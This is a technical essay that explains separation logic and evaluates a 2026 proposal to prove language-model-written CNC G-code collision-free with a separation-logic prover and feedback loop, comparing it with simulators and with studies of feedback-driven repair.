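# Separation logic as a check on code and plans written by AI models: what it catches and what it misses

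## What does the separating conjunction say, and what does a proof that uses it promise?

Separation logic is a formal system for proving facts about programs that read and change memory, above all that a program accesses only the memory it is allowed to access. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and several colleagues developed it around 2000, and engineers have since built it into working tools. O'Hearn's review of the field, *Separation Logic* (2019), describes a program analyser called Infer that was catching thousands of bugs a month at Facebook before the code reached users. The review also covers machine-checked proofs of a file system and of key modules of a commercial operating-system kernel.

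*Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs* (2026), by Yeonseok Lee of the Korean company SLING AI, applies the logic to physical space. It treats the workspace of a computer-controlled machine tool as a kind of memory, so that a crash becomes two objects occupying one location. The method has only been proposed, not built. Its definitions and rules come almost unchanged from the software version of the logic, so they are best learned there.

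Separation logic grew out of a difficulty with pointers. Since the 1960s computer scientists have proved programs correct in Hoare logic by writing formulas that describe the state before and after each command. This works well for programs that handle plain numbers but badly for programs that store addresses, because two variables may hold the same address, and then writing through one changes the value read through the other. O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) say that the difficulty of tracking these aliases causes much of the trouble in reasoning about one part of a program at a time.

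Reynolds's 2002 survey, *Separation Logic* (the same title as O'Hearn's review), shows how quickly a proof can accumulate conditions to rule out sharing. Its example is a loop that reverses a linked list in place. The loop works on two lists at once and malfunctions if they share a cell, so the proof needs the condition that no cell is reachable from both. If there is a third list that the loop should leave alone, the proof needs further conditions to keep it separate from the first two, and with ten lists there would be forty-five pairs to keep separate.

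### Heaps, and claims about them

Reynolds splits a program's state into a store and a heap. The store maps variables to values, much as a processor's registers do. The heap is a finite map h from addresses to values, and dom(h) is the set of addresses where h is defined. A program can read, write, allocate or dispose of heap cells. If it tries to read, write or dispose of an address outside dom(h), it faults and the run aborts.

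Claims about the heap start from a few basic forms. Here "cell x" is short for the cell whose address the variable x holds.

- **emp** is true of h when dom(h) is empty.
- **x ↦ v**, read "x points to v", is true of h when dom(h) = {x} and h(x) = v. The form x ↦ – leaves the contents open.
- **P * Q**, the separating conjunction, is true of h when h = h₁ ⊎ h₂ for some heaps h₁ and h₂ with no address in common, where P is true of h₁ and Q is true of h₂. (The sign ⊎ joins two heaps that do not overlap.) O'Hearn pronounces the star "and separately".
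- **x ↪ v** abbreviates x ↦ v * true. It holds of any heap that contains cell x with contents v, whatever else is there.

Suppose x is 10, y is 42, cell 10 contains 42, and cell 42 contains 10. Then x ↦ y * y ↦ x is true, because we can split the heap between the two cells so that cell 10 satisfies x ↦ y and cell 42 satisfies y ↦ x. Only the heap is split, so x and y have the same values in both assertions.

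The formula x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1 is false for every heap, because each side requires a part of the heap whose only address is x, and the two parts may not share an address. It stays false if we change the contents or replace ↦ with ↪, since each side still needs cell x for itself. Repeating a claim is harmless with the ordinary "and", written ∧, because P ∧ P is equivalent to P. The star, however, does not allow two claims on the same cell, and Lee's treatment of collisions depends on this.

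Confusing ↦ with ↪ causes a surprising number of errors. The claim x ↦ 1 is exact, meaning that the entire heap is one cell, at address x, containing 1. The claim x ↪ 1 is short for x ↦ 1 * true, and it allows the heap to have other cells because "true" holds of any heap. From x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 2 one may therefore infer x ↪ 1 but not x ↦ 1, since the heap has two cells. The difference also matters under ordinary "and". In x ↦ – ∧ y ↦ 2, both claims describe the same one-cell heap, so x and y must be the same address, whereas x ↪ – ∧ y ↪ 2 leaves open whether they are the same.

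### Writing 5 to one cell

Suppose we know only that cell x exists and cell y holds 2, as in the last formula, x ↪ – ∧ y ↪ 2. The program then runs [x] := 5, which writes 5 into cell x. Cell y still holds 2 if x and y are different addresses, but it holds 5 if they are the same. The formula allows both cases, so we can't tell which value y holds after the write.

If the precondition is instead x ↦ – * y ↦ 2, the star means that the two cells are in separate parts of the heap. Writing 5 to the cell at x therefore leaves the cell at y unchanged, and x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 2 holds afterwards.

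It matters here that the old contents of x were unknown. If the starting claim had been "x holds 1 and y holds 2", ordinary "and" would have been enough, because one cell cannot hold both numbers and so the addresses must differ. If the claim had given 2 for both, the addresses could again be the same. The star requires the cells to be distinct whatever they hold, and it does so for any number of claims at once. With the star, Reynolds's formula for the three lists no longer needs its two clauses about reachability, which leaves three list claims joined by stars and one equation about the contents of the first two.

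### Where the logic came from

The lecture slides *An Introduction to Separation Logic* trace the star to Rod Burstall's "distinct nonrepeating tree systems" of 1972, where, according to Reynolds, it was implicit. Reynolds made it explicit in lectures in the autumn of 1999, but the program rules he gave with it were flawed. Soon after, he found a sound version, as did Samin Ishtiaq and Peter O'Hearn independently. Ishtiaq and O'Hearn's *BI as an Assertion Language for Mutable Data Structures* connected it with the logic of bunched implications, a general logic of resources that O'Hearn had developed with David Pym.

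In that first sound version, every claim was partial, meaning that if it was true of some portion of memory, it stayed true when more memory was added. Reynolds had been assuming a garbage collector, which frees unused memory automatically, and partial claims are adequate for languages that have one. They cannot describe a program that frees its own memory, because any partial claim that is true of the empty heap is true of every heap, so none can state that nothing is left over. Ishtiaq and O'Hearn therefore also gave a version with exact claims, in which emp is true only of the empty heap. Most later work builds on this version. Hongseok Yang, then a doctoral student, supplied much of the theory of why the rules are sound and what they can prove.

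### What a triple guarantees

A triple {P} C {Q} joins a command C to a precondition P and a postcondition Q. It is valid when two things are true of every state in which P holds:

1. No run of C from that state faults.
2. Every run of C that ends, ends in a state in which Q holds.

The proof has to cover every run because allocation may pick any free address. When P and Q belong to a function that other code will call, programmers refer to the pair as a contract.

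In Hoare's original system, the triple {true} C {true} is trivially true. In separation logic the first condition can make it false, as Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang point out in *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic*. For example, {true} [x] := 7 {true} is false because some heaps have no cell x, and the write faults on those. The precondition must include at least x ↪ –. In general, a precondition must cover every cell the command uses, except those the command itself allocates. Reynolds concludes that a proved program needs no run-time checks for memory faults, provided that people start it only in states where the precondition is true.

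The definition doesn't require C to terminate. An infinite loop that touches no memory satisfies {emp} C {false}, because it never faults and never reaches a final state where the postcondition could fail. Reynolds also defines a stronger "total" triple, which requires every run to terminate. Proving it takes a separate termination argument, and a verifier that proves only the ordinary triple can accept a program that hangs.

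A false precondition is worse because it makes every triple true. The definition of {P} C {Q} covers only states in which P holds, so if there are none, C has no starting state from which it could fault or violate Q. No state satisfies x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1, so {x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1} C {Q} holds for any command C and any postcondition Q, even if C writes to an unallocated address. Logicians treat this as routine. Calcagno and colleagues, for example, use {false} c {false} as the axiom for a basic command when they want to assume nothing about it.

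A contradictory precondition can mislead anyone relying on a proof, because it seldom looks contradictory. A contract might require x ↦ – * y ↦ – in one line and x = y twenty lines later. If the contradiction is in what the *next* command requires, the prover cannot derive it from the current state and the proof fails, which is how the logic catches an overlap. But if the contradiction is already in the starting assumptions, everything follows from it and the proof succeeds. Someone therefore has to check separately that at least one state satisfies the precondition, and preferably that the program's actual starting state does.

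### The frame rule

The basic axioms of the logic each concern a single cell. For writing, the axiom is {x ↦ –} [x] := v {x ↦ v}. For disposal it is {x ↦ –} dispose x {emp}. O'Hearn reports that people meeting them for the first time tend to be shocked at how simple they are, since earlier systems needed elaborate formulas for what one write might do to a whole web of pointers. The frame rule makes the simple axioms enough:

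> From {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}, provided that C assigns to no variable that R mentions.

R is the frame, the part of the state that C leaves alone. If P is x ↦ –, C is [x] := 5 and R is y ↦ 2, the rule yields {x ↦ – * y ↦ 2} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 2}, which proves the earlier example. Hoare logic has a similar rule with ∧ in place of the star, but that rule is unsound for programs with pointers because x and y may refer to the same cell.

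O'Hearn named the frame rule after the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the problem of describing what an action changes without listing everything it leaves the same. The rule supports the principle in *Local Reasoning about Programs that Alter Data Structures* (O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang, 2001) that a person writing a contract should need to mention only the command's footprint, meaning the cells the command needs in order to run.

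A function that deletes a binary tree shows what the frame rule saves. O'Hearn gives it the contract {tree(r)} deletetree(r) {emp}, where tree(r) is true of a heap that contains exactly the nodes of the tree at r. The function calls itself on the left subtree, then on the right subtree, and then frees the root. At the first call the heap is root * left tree * right tree, but the contract describes only one tree. The frame rule lets the proof set aside the root and the right tree as R and add them back unchanged after the call. After the second call only the root is left, and freeing it leaves the heap empty, as the contract requires. Without the rule, the contract would also have to describe everything that a deletion does *not* change, just so that the proof could handle the recursive calls.

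The rule is sound only for commands that behave locally, and Calcagno and colleagues set out what that means in two conditions:

- If C cannot fault on a heap h₀, it cannot fault on a larger heap h₀ ⊎ h₁.
- If C cannot fault on h₀, and a run on h₀ ⊎ h₁ ends in h′, then h′ = h₀′ ⊎ h₁ for some h₀′ that C could have reached from h₀ alone.

The first condition means that extra memory never makes a safe command unsafe, and the second means that the command leaves the extra memory unchanged. Together they are equivalent to the soundness of the frame rule. The direction that matters in practice is that the conditions imply soundness, and Reynolds argues for it as follows. Suppose {P} C {Q} is valid and the heap satisfies P * R, so that it splits into h₀, where P holds, and h₁, where R holds. C cannot fault on h₀, because the triple is valid, so by the first condition it cannot fault on the whole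 heap. If C ends, then by the second condition the final heap is h₀′ ⊎ h₁, where h₀′ is a possible result of running C on h₀ alone. Q holds of h₀′ because the triple is valid. R still holds of h₁ because h₁ is unchanged and the proviso about variables ensures that R keeps its meaning. So Q * R holds of the final heap.

Commands that break the conditions are easy to invent. Calcagno and colleagues mention one that sets every allocated cell to 0. Run on a heap with only cell x, it satisfies {x ↦ 2} C {x ↦ 0}. If we add y ↦ 2 as a frame, the rule would let us conclude that y still holds 2, but the command sets y to 0 as well. The rule is safe for languages such as C and Java because they typically offer no such command.

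A new application must be shown to provide the same assurance, and Lee's machine-tool language, as written, does not quite provide it. The language includes an "assert" command that faults unless the heap satisfies a given claim P. If P is exact, the command can pass on a small heap and fault on a larger one that only adds a clamp elsewhere, which violates the first condition. Asserting P * true instead of P would fix this.

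Yang also proved a converse for the usual memory commands. The one-cell axioms, the frame rule and a few standard rules are enough to derive every true triple about those commands.

### Two programs at once

Concurrent separation logic, which O'Hearn proposed in the early 2000s, extends the method to programs that run at the same time. Its parallel rule is:

> From {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}, infer {P₁ * P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ * Q₂}.

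The sign ∥ means that the two commands run in parallel. As with the frame rule, neither may change variables that the other's proof relies on. If the starting heap splits into one part for each command, neither can interfere with the other, and it is enough to prove each one alone. The proof need not cover the ways in which their steps might interleave, which are usually far too many to list. The two recursive calls in the tree example can run in parallel under this rule, since left tree * right tree is the precondition it needs. Hoare had published a rule of this kind decades earlier, with ∧ and a set of side conditions. O'Hearn recalls that Hoare exclaimed "We can prove parallel quicksort!" on seeing the version with the star.

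Concurrency also changed how people read the formulas. O'Hearn's review describes a program in which one thread allocates a cell and puts its address into a buffer, and a second thread takes the address out and frees the cell. After the first thread hands over the address, its part of the proof contains only emp. The cell still exists, so emp now means that this thread owns nothing, not that memory is empty. Ownership is the exclusive right, within the proof, to read, change or give up a location. That right has passed to the second thread, whose part of the proof now contains y ↦ –. If the first thread tried to write to the cell after the hand-over, its proof would fail because its part no longer includes the cell.

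Exclusive ownership is stricter than safety requires, because two threads can safely read the same cell if neither writes to it. Calcagno and colleagues describe a refinement in which a claim on a cell carries a fraction between 0 and 1. The separating conjunction can then join two half claims on the same cell, as long as they agree on its contents, and the halves can later be combined into a whole. Under the usual interpretation, a thread can read the cell with any fraction but needs the whole to write to it.

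Transfer of ownership made the logic powerful but hard to justify. O'Hearn tried and failed to prove the concurrent rules sound in 2001 and 2002. Stephen Brookes found a proof in 2004, and the two shared the 2016 Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science. Brookes's proof covered only computer memory. A later proof by Calcagno and colleagues covers any kind of state whose separate pieces combine according to certain rules, provided each basic command satisfies the frame rule. A proposal like Lee's therefore has a respectable theoretical basis if its commands meet that condition.

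### Generator and verifier

*Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (Lee, 2026) pairs a language model that writes programs for a machine tool with a separation-logic prover that tries to prove each program free of collisions. When a proof fails, the prover returns the region of space where the overlap lies, and the model tries again until a proof succeeds. The same arrangement works for ordinary software, where a failed proof may point to a memory fault. An unreliable model does not weaken the guarantee, which depends on the prover, the rules it applies and a precondition that is true of the machine when the program starts.

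## How does a map of occupied space turn a machine crash into a failed proof?

Computer-controlled machine tools run on G-code, a language in which most lines specify a single move. G00 X9 is a rapid move, which sends the tool to position 9 on the X axis as fast as the machine can go. The tool must touch nothing on the way. G01 X6 F100 is a cutting move, which goes to position 6 at a set feed rate and may remove material. The program contains no description of the stock (the material to cut) or the fixtures (the clamps and machine parts that the tool must never hit), so a program that ran safely can crash the machine after someone moves a clamp.

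Lee supplies the missing description as a map, which gives each small cube of the workspace an address and records what occupies it. Every move becomes a request for a set of addresses, and a prover tries to show that those addresses are available to the tool.

### The model that writes the program

Lee takes the generator from earlier work. Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert (2025), in *GLLM*, fine-tuned StarCoder-3B, a small open model for writing code, on G-code from public GitHub repositories. A user describes a job in ordinary words. The model picks out the parameters, such as workpiece size, cutting depth and feed rate, and the system asks for any that are missing and draws the tool's path for the user to approve. Then the model writes the program, which has to pass several checks:

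- Every command must appear on a list of known instructions, so "G022", a slip for G02, fails.
- No command may come after M30, which ends the program.
- No rapid move may occur while the program has the tool in a cutting state.
- In drilling, the tool may not move sideways below a set safe height.
- The path in X and Y must stay close to the path that the user approved.

The last check measures the Hausdorff distance between the two paths, which is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the system adds it to the prompt and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

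None of these checks covers clamps. The third tracks which commands are active but not where the stock is. The fifth compares the program with the user's drawing, so if the approved path runs through a fixture, a program that follows it still passes. The fifth also ignores height, so a program that cuts 10 mm too deep can still get zero, the best score.

Abdelaal and colleagues tried four models on six jobs, five runs each, including milling a square, a circle and a pocket with two islands, and drilling a grid of holes. With free-form descriptions, the two best models, one of them the fine-tuned StarCoder, succeeded about 80% of the time. With the parameters laid out in a fixed structure, both reached 100%. Giving the models extra text retrieved from machining manuals lowered the success rate of all four. Success meant passing the system's own checks, so the 100% doesn't show whether the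 programs avoid collisions. Lee wants the prover to check for those.

### From a CAD file to numbered cells

Lee's pipeline begins with a STEP file, a standard format for exchanging three-dimensional models. A short Python script opens the file with OpenCASCADE, an open-source geometry library, and goes through the solid's surfaces one at a time. Lee reports running only this part of the pipeline. On a test part from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the script listed 139 surfaces, including a cylinder (number 6) of radius 20 mm centred at (−245, 0, −100).

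That output is far too incomplete to serve as a map of occupied space. The script prints a radius and a centre for cylinders and spheres, but only the type of every other surface. A plane can't mark the edge of a region without a position. A cylinder with no length or direction could be anywhere along its axis, and the same entry could describe a peg or a hole. The script also provides no labels for stock, fixture or finished part, and Lee treats surface 6 of the test part as if it were a clamp. OpenCASCADE can compute the missing geometry, so the gap reflects unfinished programming more than a flaw in the idea, but the labels would have to come from a person or from separate files.

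The geometry then goes into both the model's prompt and the map. The prompt lists the machine's travel limits, the tool's radius and length, and the bounds of the stock and fixtures, enlarged by a safety margin of, say, 2 mm. Planning around the enlarged bounds is meant to make the model fail less often on its first try.

To build the map, a parser multiplies each coordinate by a constant and converts it to a whole number. With a constant of 10, a cell is 0.1 mm wide and X12.345 falls in cell 123. Smaller cells need more computing resources, since a workspace half a metre long in each direction has 125 million cells at 1 mm and 125 billion at 0.1 mm. Lee leaves the data structures for handling that many cells to future work.

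### The space a move needs

The parser next works out which cells a move will pass through. It starts from the straight line between the endpoints for a cutting move and from a whole box for a rapid move. The box makes sense because on many machines each axis runs at its own top speed during a rapid move, so the tool doesn't travel in a straight line.

The path is a line with no thickness, but the tool has width, so the parser combines the two with a Minkowski sum. For two sets of cells A and B, this sum, written A ⊕ B, contains every result of adding a member of A to a member of B. For example, if a one-dimensional path runs through cells 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the tool is two cells wide, written as {0, 1}, the sum is {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. This is the swept volume, all the cells the tool passes through during the move.

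Real machines deviate from their commands because the motors lag, the spindle wobbles and the tool bends under load. Lee allows for this with padding, a second Minkowski sum that extends the swept volume by ε cells in every direction, so the full footprint is path ⊕ tool ⊕ padding. With ε = 1, the padding set in one dimension is {−1, 0, 1}, and the move now needs cells 2 to 8. In three dimensions the padding is a cube 2ε + 1 cells wide, so ε = 2 gives 125 cells around each point.

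Lee's text also describes expanding the obstacles by the same margin before adding them to the map. An implementation that did both would require about 4 mm of clearance for a 2 mm margin.

The geometric calculations finish before the prover runs. The prover's input is lists of whole-number addresses, with no sines, decimals or tool shapes.

### Four states and two rules

The map is a heap, as defined in the previous section. Each location is a cell with three whole-number coordinates, and its contents are one of four states: Tool, Environment (a fixture or part of the machine), Stock or Empty. The formula R(C, θ) is true when the heap consists of exactly the cells in C, all in state θ. It is equivalent to one points-to claim per cell, joined by stars.

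The state Empty is easy to confuse with the formula emp. A cell in state Empty is unoccupied space that the proof owns and the tool may enter, whereas emp describes a heap with no cells.

A heap is a function that gives each cell only one state, so the map can't show a collision, which appears instead in the claims the proof makes about cells. If a tool needs cell (0, 1, 0) and a clamp already occupies it, the proof has to join (0, 1, 0) ↦ Tool and (0, 1, 0) ↦ Environment with a star. No heap satisfies that, so the proof fails.

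In the rules for the two moves, "start" and "end" are the cells that the tool occupies before and after, "swept" is the padded footprint, and a minus sign removes one set of cells from another. For a rapid move:

> If swept shares no cell with the fixtures or the stock, then
> {R(start, Tool) * R(swept − start, Empty) * R(fixtures, Environment)} G00 {R(end, Tool) * R(swept − end, Empty) * R(fixtures, Environment)}.

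Before a move, every cell in the tool's path must be free air. After the move, the tool occupies its final cells and the cells behind it are free again. If those cells were not freed, each move would leave a "ghost tool" on the map at the old position.

A cutting move may pass through air or stock:

> If every cell of swept − start is stock or empty, then
> {R(start, Tool) * R(stock, Stock) * R(empty, Empty) * R(fixtures, Environment)} G01 {R(end, Tool) * R(stock − swept, Stock) * R(empty ∪ (swept − end), Empty) * R(fixtures, Environment)}.

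Stock in the tool's way becomes Empty, which is how the map keeps up with the cutting.

Lee's cutting rule, as printed, contains a slip. If a cut ends in air, its final cells were already in the set "empty", and the postcondition does not remove them, so it lists the same cells as both Tool and Empty. The next line of the program would start from that contradiction, and a prover that applied the rule literally could approve any move. Subtracting "end" from the empty set fixes the rule. Lee's separate cell-by-cell definition of the move already gives the right result, so the mistake is only in the proof rule.

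### The clamp example

Lee's worked example is one-dimensional, with eleven cells, a tool one cell wide and no padding. The tool starts at cell 0, the stock occupies cells 4 to 6, and a clamp occupies cells 8 and 9. The three-line program makes a rapid move to 3, a cut to 6, and a rapid move to 9. In the table, T is Tool, S is Stock, E is Environment and a dot is Empty.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
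|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | T | · | · | · | S | S | S | · | E | E | · |
| After G00 X3 | · | · | · | T | S | S | S | · | E | E | · |
| After G01 X6 | · | · | · | · | · | · | T | · | E | E | · |

The first move requires cells 1, 2 and 3 to be Empty, and they are. The move doesn't touch the stock or the free cells 7 and 10, so the frame rule lets the prover set them aside and put them back afterwards. The second move requires cells 4, 5 and 6 to be stock or air. All three are stock, so the proof succeeds, and the map records them as cut, with the tool now in the last one.

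The third move sweeps cells 6 to 9. The rule requires 7, 8 and 9 to be Empty, but the second move left 8 and 9 as Environment, and the logic provides no way to derive Empty from Environment. The rule's opening condition fails too, since {6, 7, 8, 9} and {8, 9} share two cells. The proof stops, and the prover reports what Lee calls a spatial data race, named after the software fault in which two threads use the same memory address at once without coordination.

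With just one cell of padding, the harmless approach to 3 would extend into cell 4, where the stock begins, and the prover would reject the first line of the program.

Together, the two rules catch rapid moves into stock or fixtures, and cutting moves into fixtures. A cutting move into stock always passes, even if it ruins the part.

The frame rule works here only if a move faults on a missing cell, as a program does on a missing address. Lee defines a fault for G00 as a sweep that meets a cell marked Environment or Stock, but does not specify what happens at a cell absent from the heap. If the tool could pass freely through absent cells, a move might be safe on a small heap and fault once someone adds a clamp, which would break the first of the two conditions for a sound frame rule.

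### Two tools, and a table that turns

Lee's first paper uses concurrent separation logic to extend the map to machines with several moving parts. Two tools that work in separate regions each get their own part of the heap, and the parallel rule lets each tool be proved safe separately.

To pass a workpiece between tools, the machine needs a zone that both can enter. Lee requires every cell in this zone to be Empty whenever neither tool is using it, and calls this invariant I. The rule is that if {P * I} C {Q * I} holds, a tool can claim the zone, run C and give the zone back, with P true before and Q after. In the example, tool A enters the zone, drops off a part and retracts, which is supposed to restore the invariant. But the cells the part occupies are Stock, so the invariant fails. As Lee sets it up, the rule only covers a tool that leaves nothing in the zone. A usable version would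 need an invariant such as "the zone is Empty, or it contains one workpiece and is otherwise Empty".

On five-axis machines, the table can turn the workpiece while the tool moves, so the parser computes a swept volume for the stock as well as the tool. For example, if the table makes a quarter turn, a piece of stock at (10, 0, 0) passes through (10, 1, 0), (9, 2, 0) and so on along an arc to (0, 10, 0). The two volumes must not overlap in a rapid move, but they may in a cutting move, where the overlap becomes Empty. Because the volumes don't include timing, the overlap can contain cells that the tool and the stock passed through at different moments, where the tool cut nothing.

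### What the model gets back

When a proof fails, the prover has a set of overlapping cells, possibly thousands. Sending them all would fill the model's context window, so Lee reduces them to a bounding box, given by the smallest and largest coordinate on each axis. In the clamp example, the box is cells 8 to 9.

A template turns the box into a written instruction. Lee's sample message quotes the faulty line, a cutting move to X50 Y50 Z−5, and gives the bounds of the conflict as X from 45 to 55, Y from 45 to 55 and Z from −10 to 0. The instruction is to rewrite the program between lines 40 and 50, stay outside those bounds and consider lifting the tool before moving sideways. The model receives this message with the original request and its failed program. The parser and prover then check the new version, and the loop ends only when the whole program has a proof.

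The box omits information that a repair may need, because it covers only the overlap and not the whole obstacle. If the clamp ran from 8 to 12, the box for a move to 9 would still cover only 8 and 9, and a model that relied on it could steer into the rest of the clamp. If one move hits two clamps with free space between them, a single box covers the free space as well. Some failures also have no detour. In the worked example, the destination, X9, is inside the clamp, so no route to it can pass the check. Abdelaal and colleagues cap the number of attempts, but Lee describes no cap, and without one the loop would run on such a job until someone stopped it.

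Lee claims that the loop's feedback contains no false positives, that the model "rapidly converges on a safe solution", and that the mechanism guarantees physical safety. But Lee reports no run of the loop on any program, and writes that "comprehensive experimental validation remains an ongoing effort". Lee's plans include a comparison with VERICUT, a commercial machining simulator. As of early December 2026, neither Lee nor anyone else seems to have published such a test.

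The safety claim depends on the prover and the map, not on how good the model is. Convergence depends on how language models respond to a message about where they went wrong, and other researchers have measured those responses.

### Do located error messages help?

The closest evidence on machining comes from *MillBill* (2026), which cites Lee's second paper as related work but tests a different division of labour. A mid-sized open language model, Qwen3.8-27B, chooses the operations, cutters and cutting depths but writes no coordinates. Ordinary geometric software produces the G-code, simulates the cut and reports each deviation along with the operation that caused it. The share of a part's surface within 0.1 mm of the design, averaged over 100 parts, was 95.6% after one build, 97.2% after two and 97.4% after three.

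Feedback helped, but it is hard to credit the model with much of the gain, because the software makes some of the corrections itself and reached 97.0% without a language model. The model did make a useful repair on one part. The first build had gouged 7.5% of the surface, so the model dropped a deburring step, and the gouging disappeared. But it was choosing from a short list of permitted fixes, which is much easier than planning a new route around a box.

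When the same Qwen model wrote its own G-code, as Lee's generator does, it scored 7.9% after two rounds of feedback from the simulator, counting only the 82 parts for which it produced a valid program. The uncut blocks of material would have scored 10.6%. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, reached 94.3% with no feedback on its programs. The choice of model seems to matter much more than the error messages for writing coordinates. None of these figures measures crashes into clamps, because *MillBill* does not model fixtures.

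Direct tests on G-code are otherwise scarce. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 could spot errors by comparing programs with screenshots of a lathe's control panel, but not whether it could repair them.

The closest match to Lee's message is an experiment on grid puzzles in *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026). Models that received the type of error and the failing cells solved 35.4% of the puzzles. Models that received only "pass" or "fail" solved 36.1%, and five fresh attempts with no feedback solved 36.5%. Models that received pictures of the failure solved 39.6%, but with equal computation, the pictures gave no reliable advantage over fresh attempts.

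The same experiment suggests why. With pictures, the models fixed the fault they had seen in 175 of 417 first revisions, compared with 70 for fresh attempts, so they were using the feedback. But 132 of those 175 revisions failed somewhere else. A toolpath that avoids one clamp but hits the next would fail in the same way, and nothing in Lee's loop prevents a long series of such repairs.

Results for robot programs are more mixed. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) took 252 failed programs for a simulated robot arm and gave a small code model five retries on each. The model fixed 85.3% of them when given short written instructions chosen to fit the failure, and 68.3% when given no feedback. With instructions chosen for a different failure on the same task, it fixed 86.1%. The benefit apparently came from general advice about the task, which the model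 could have had from the start. This is mildly encouraging for the other half of Lee's design, the prompt that lists the inflated clamps before the first attempt.

Aphale and Singh's results are less encouraging for Lee's loop, which also puts the failed program in front of the model. When they showed the model its failed program and asked for an edit, the rescue rate fell to 21.4%, though the wording of the request changed as well, so the cause is uncertain. Fixed advice also backfired on a task it did not suit. The model had to pick up a nut by its rim, but the template's advice was to grasp objects at the centre, and recovery dropped from 97.5% to 82.5%. Lee's sample message recommends lifting the tool, which is good advice for a clamp on an open table but not for a tool working underneath an overhang.

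Measurements do help in some settings. In *Inhabitant* (2026), an agent controls a simulated human body that moves through furnished scenes. Without numerical measurements, it solved only two fewer tasks, but it needed about 50% more tries and its body hit things roughly twice as often. The pictures it still received showed that a try had failed but not by how much. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) compared detailed with simple feedback for planning in systems that combine software and physical equipment. Detailed feedback gave higher success rates with all three models, up to 87.9% with GPT-5.

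A bounding box is also a measurement, but it gives only coordinates. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) found that agents can have every coordinate they need and still fail to work out how the objects are positioned relative to each other. The agents noticed local errors but had trouble combining obstacles, clearances and the shape of a held object into one plan. Lee's message might therefore work better if it also gave the full extent of the clamp and the clearance above it, both of which the map already contains. A fair trial would start from the same failed G-code programs and compare the fuller message with the plain box, with a box from another program, and with fresh attempts that use the same number of tokens.

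## What does the logic add to a collision test, and which safe moves does it reject?

Engineers usually check machine-tool programs by simulation, in which software moves a model of the tool through a model of the workspace and reports any collisions. Lee objects that engineers must rerun a simulation whenever the job changes, and that a simulation is never a proof. But Lee's parser replaces everything with numbered cells before the prover starts, and there a proof and an ordinary collision test give the same result.

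### The star as a set intersection

Let T be the cells that a move needs and F the cells that the fixtures occupy. Some heap satisfies R(T, Tool) * R(F, Environment) exactly when T and F share no cells.

If a heap satisfies the formula, it splits into two parts that share no address. The addresses in the parts are exactly T and F, so T and F are disjoint. Conversely, if T and F are disjoint, we can label every cell in T as Tool and every cell in F as Environment. No cell gets two labels, so the result is a heap, and it satisfies the formula.

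In the clamp example, one line of Python that intersects {6, 7, 8, 9} with {8, 9} finds the same two cells as the failed proof. Lee defines a conflict the same way, as the intersection of the tool's addresses with the fixtures' addresses. The first condition of the proof rule for rapid moves is an intersection test, so a set operation finds the crash before the prover can apply the rule.

Motion planners use the same test without separation logic. In *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a path avoids an obstacle point exactly when the point lies outside the path's swept volume. Computing that volume is the hard part. Markowicz, Motes and colleagues (2026) explain in *MR-SPITE* that an exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so collision checkers use approximations such as boxes or sets of cells. Wang, Yang and colleagues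 (2025) add in *Swept Volume Computation with Enhanced Geometric Detail Preservation* that current methods either lose detail or become unreliable when surfaces interact in complicated ways. Lee's parser has to deal with these problems before the prover starts, and the logic doesn't help.

### What simulators already check

Commercial simulators make many of the same checks. According to Vericut's product page, *CNC Simulation Software*, the simulator checks the tool's entire path for collisions and close calls. Autodesk describes similar checks in Fusion, which cover the tool, its holder, the fixtures and the stock as it changes shape. Lee calls simulations "often stochastic", which is an odd description of products that run the actual program against a fixed geometric model.

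Some systems also check for collisions while the machine is running. Murtezaoglu (2025), in *Eliminating all CNC Machine Crashes by 2030?*, describes one that his company, ModuleWorks, developed with a machine builder. The controller reports where the machine's parts will be about one second later. The software works out the path of every moving part, subtracts the material already cut, and stops the machine if it predicts a collision.

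Lee's point about proof is fair, because many collision checkers test sampled positions along a path and can miss a thin obstacle between two samples. Lee's swept volume covers the whole path, but a simulator could use one too.

ModuleWorks also faced the problem of labels, which Lee's geometry script does not solve. A machine's geometry stays the same, but the tool, holder and clamps change from job to job, and the system worked only if someone entered their shapes exactly. The company therefore published MDES, a free data format for passing this information from design software to the machine. Lee's map requires the same information, and MDES looks like a better source for it than a bare list of surfaces.

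### What is left for the frame rule

The frame rule allows a proof about one region to survive changes elsewhere. The first two lines of the clamp example use only cells 0 to 6, so a prover could establish this triple:

> {R({0}, Tool) * R({1, 2, 3}, Empty) * R({4, 5, 6}, Stock)} G00 X3; G01 X6 {R({6}, Tool) * R({0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, Empty)}

If someone then moves the clamp from cells 8 and 9 to cells 9 and 10, the proof still holds. The only new check is that the clamp stays out of cells 0 to 6. This would answer Lee's complaint about rerunning simulations.

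Lee's cutting rule doesn't allow it, however. Its precondition lists all the stock, all the free cells and all the fixtures, and together with the tool these make up the whole workspace, so nothing is left to be the frame. A local rule would mention only the cells in the tool's way. Write "cut" for those that hold stock and "air" for those that are free:

> {R(start, Tool) * R(cut, Stock) * R(air, Empty)} G01 {R(end, Tool) * R(swept − end, Empty)}

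The fixtures can be left out because a move that swept through one could never meet this precondition. The rule for rapid moves could leave them out for the same reason.

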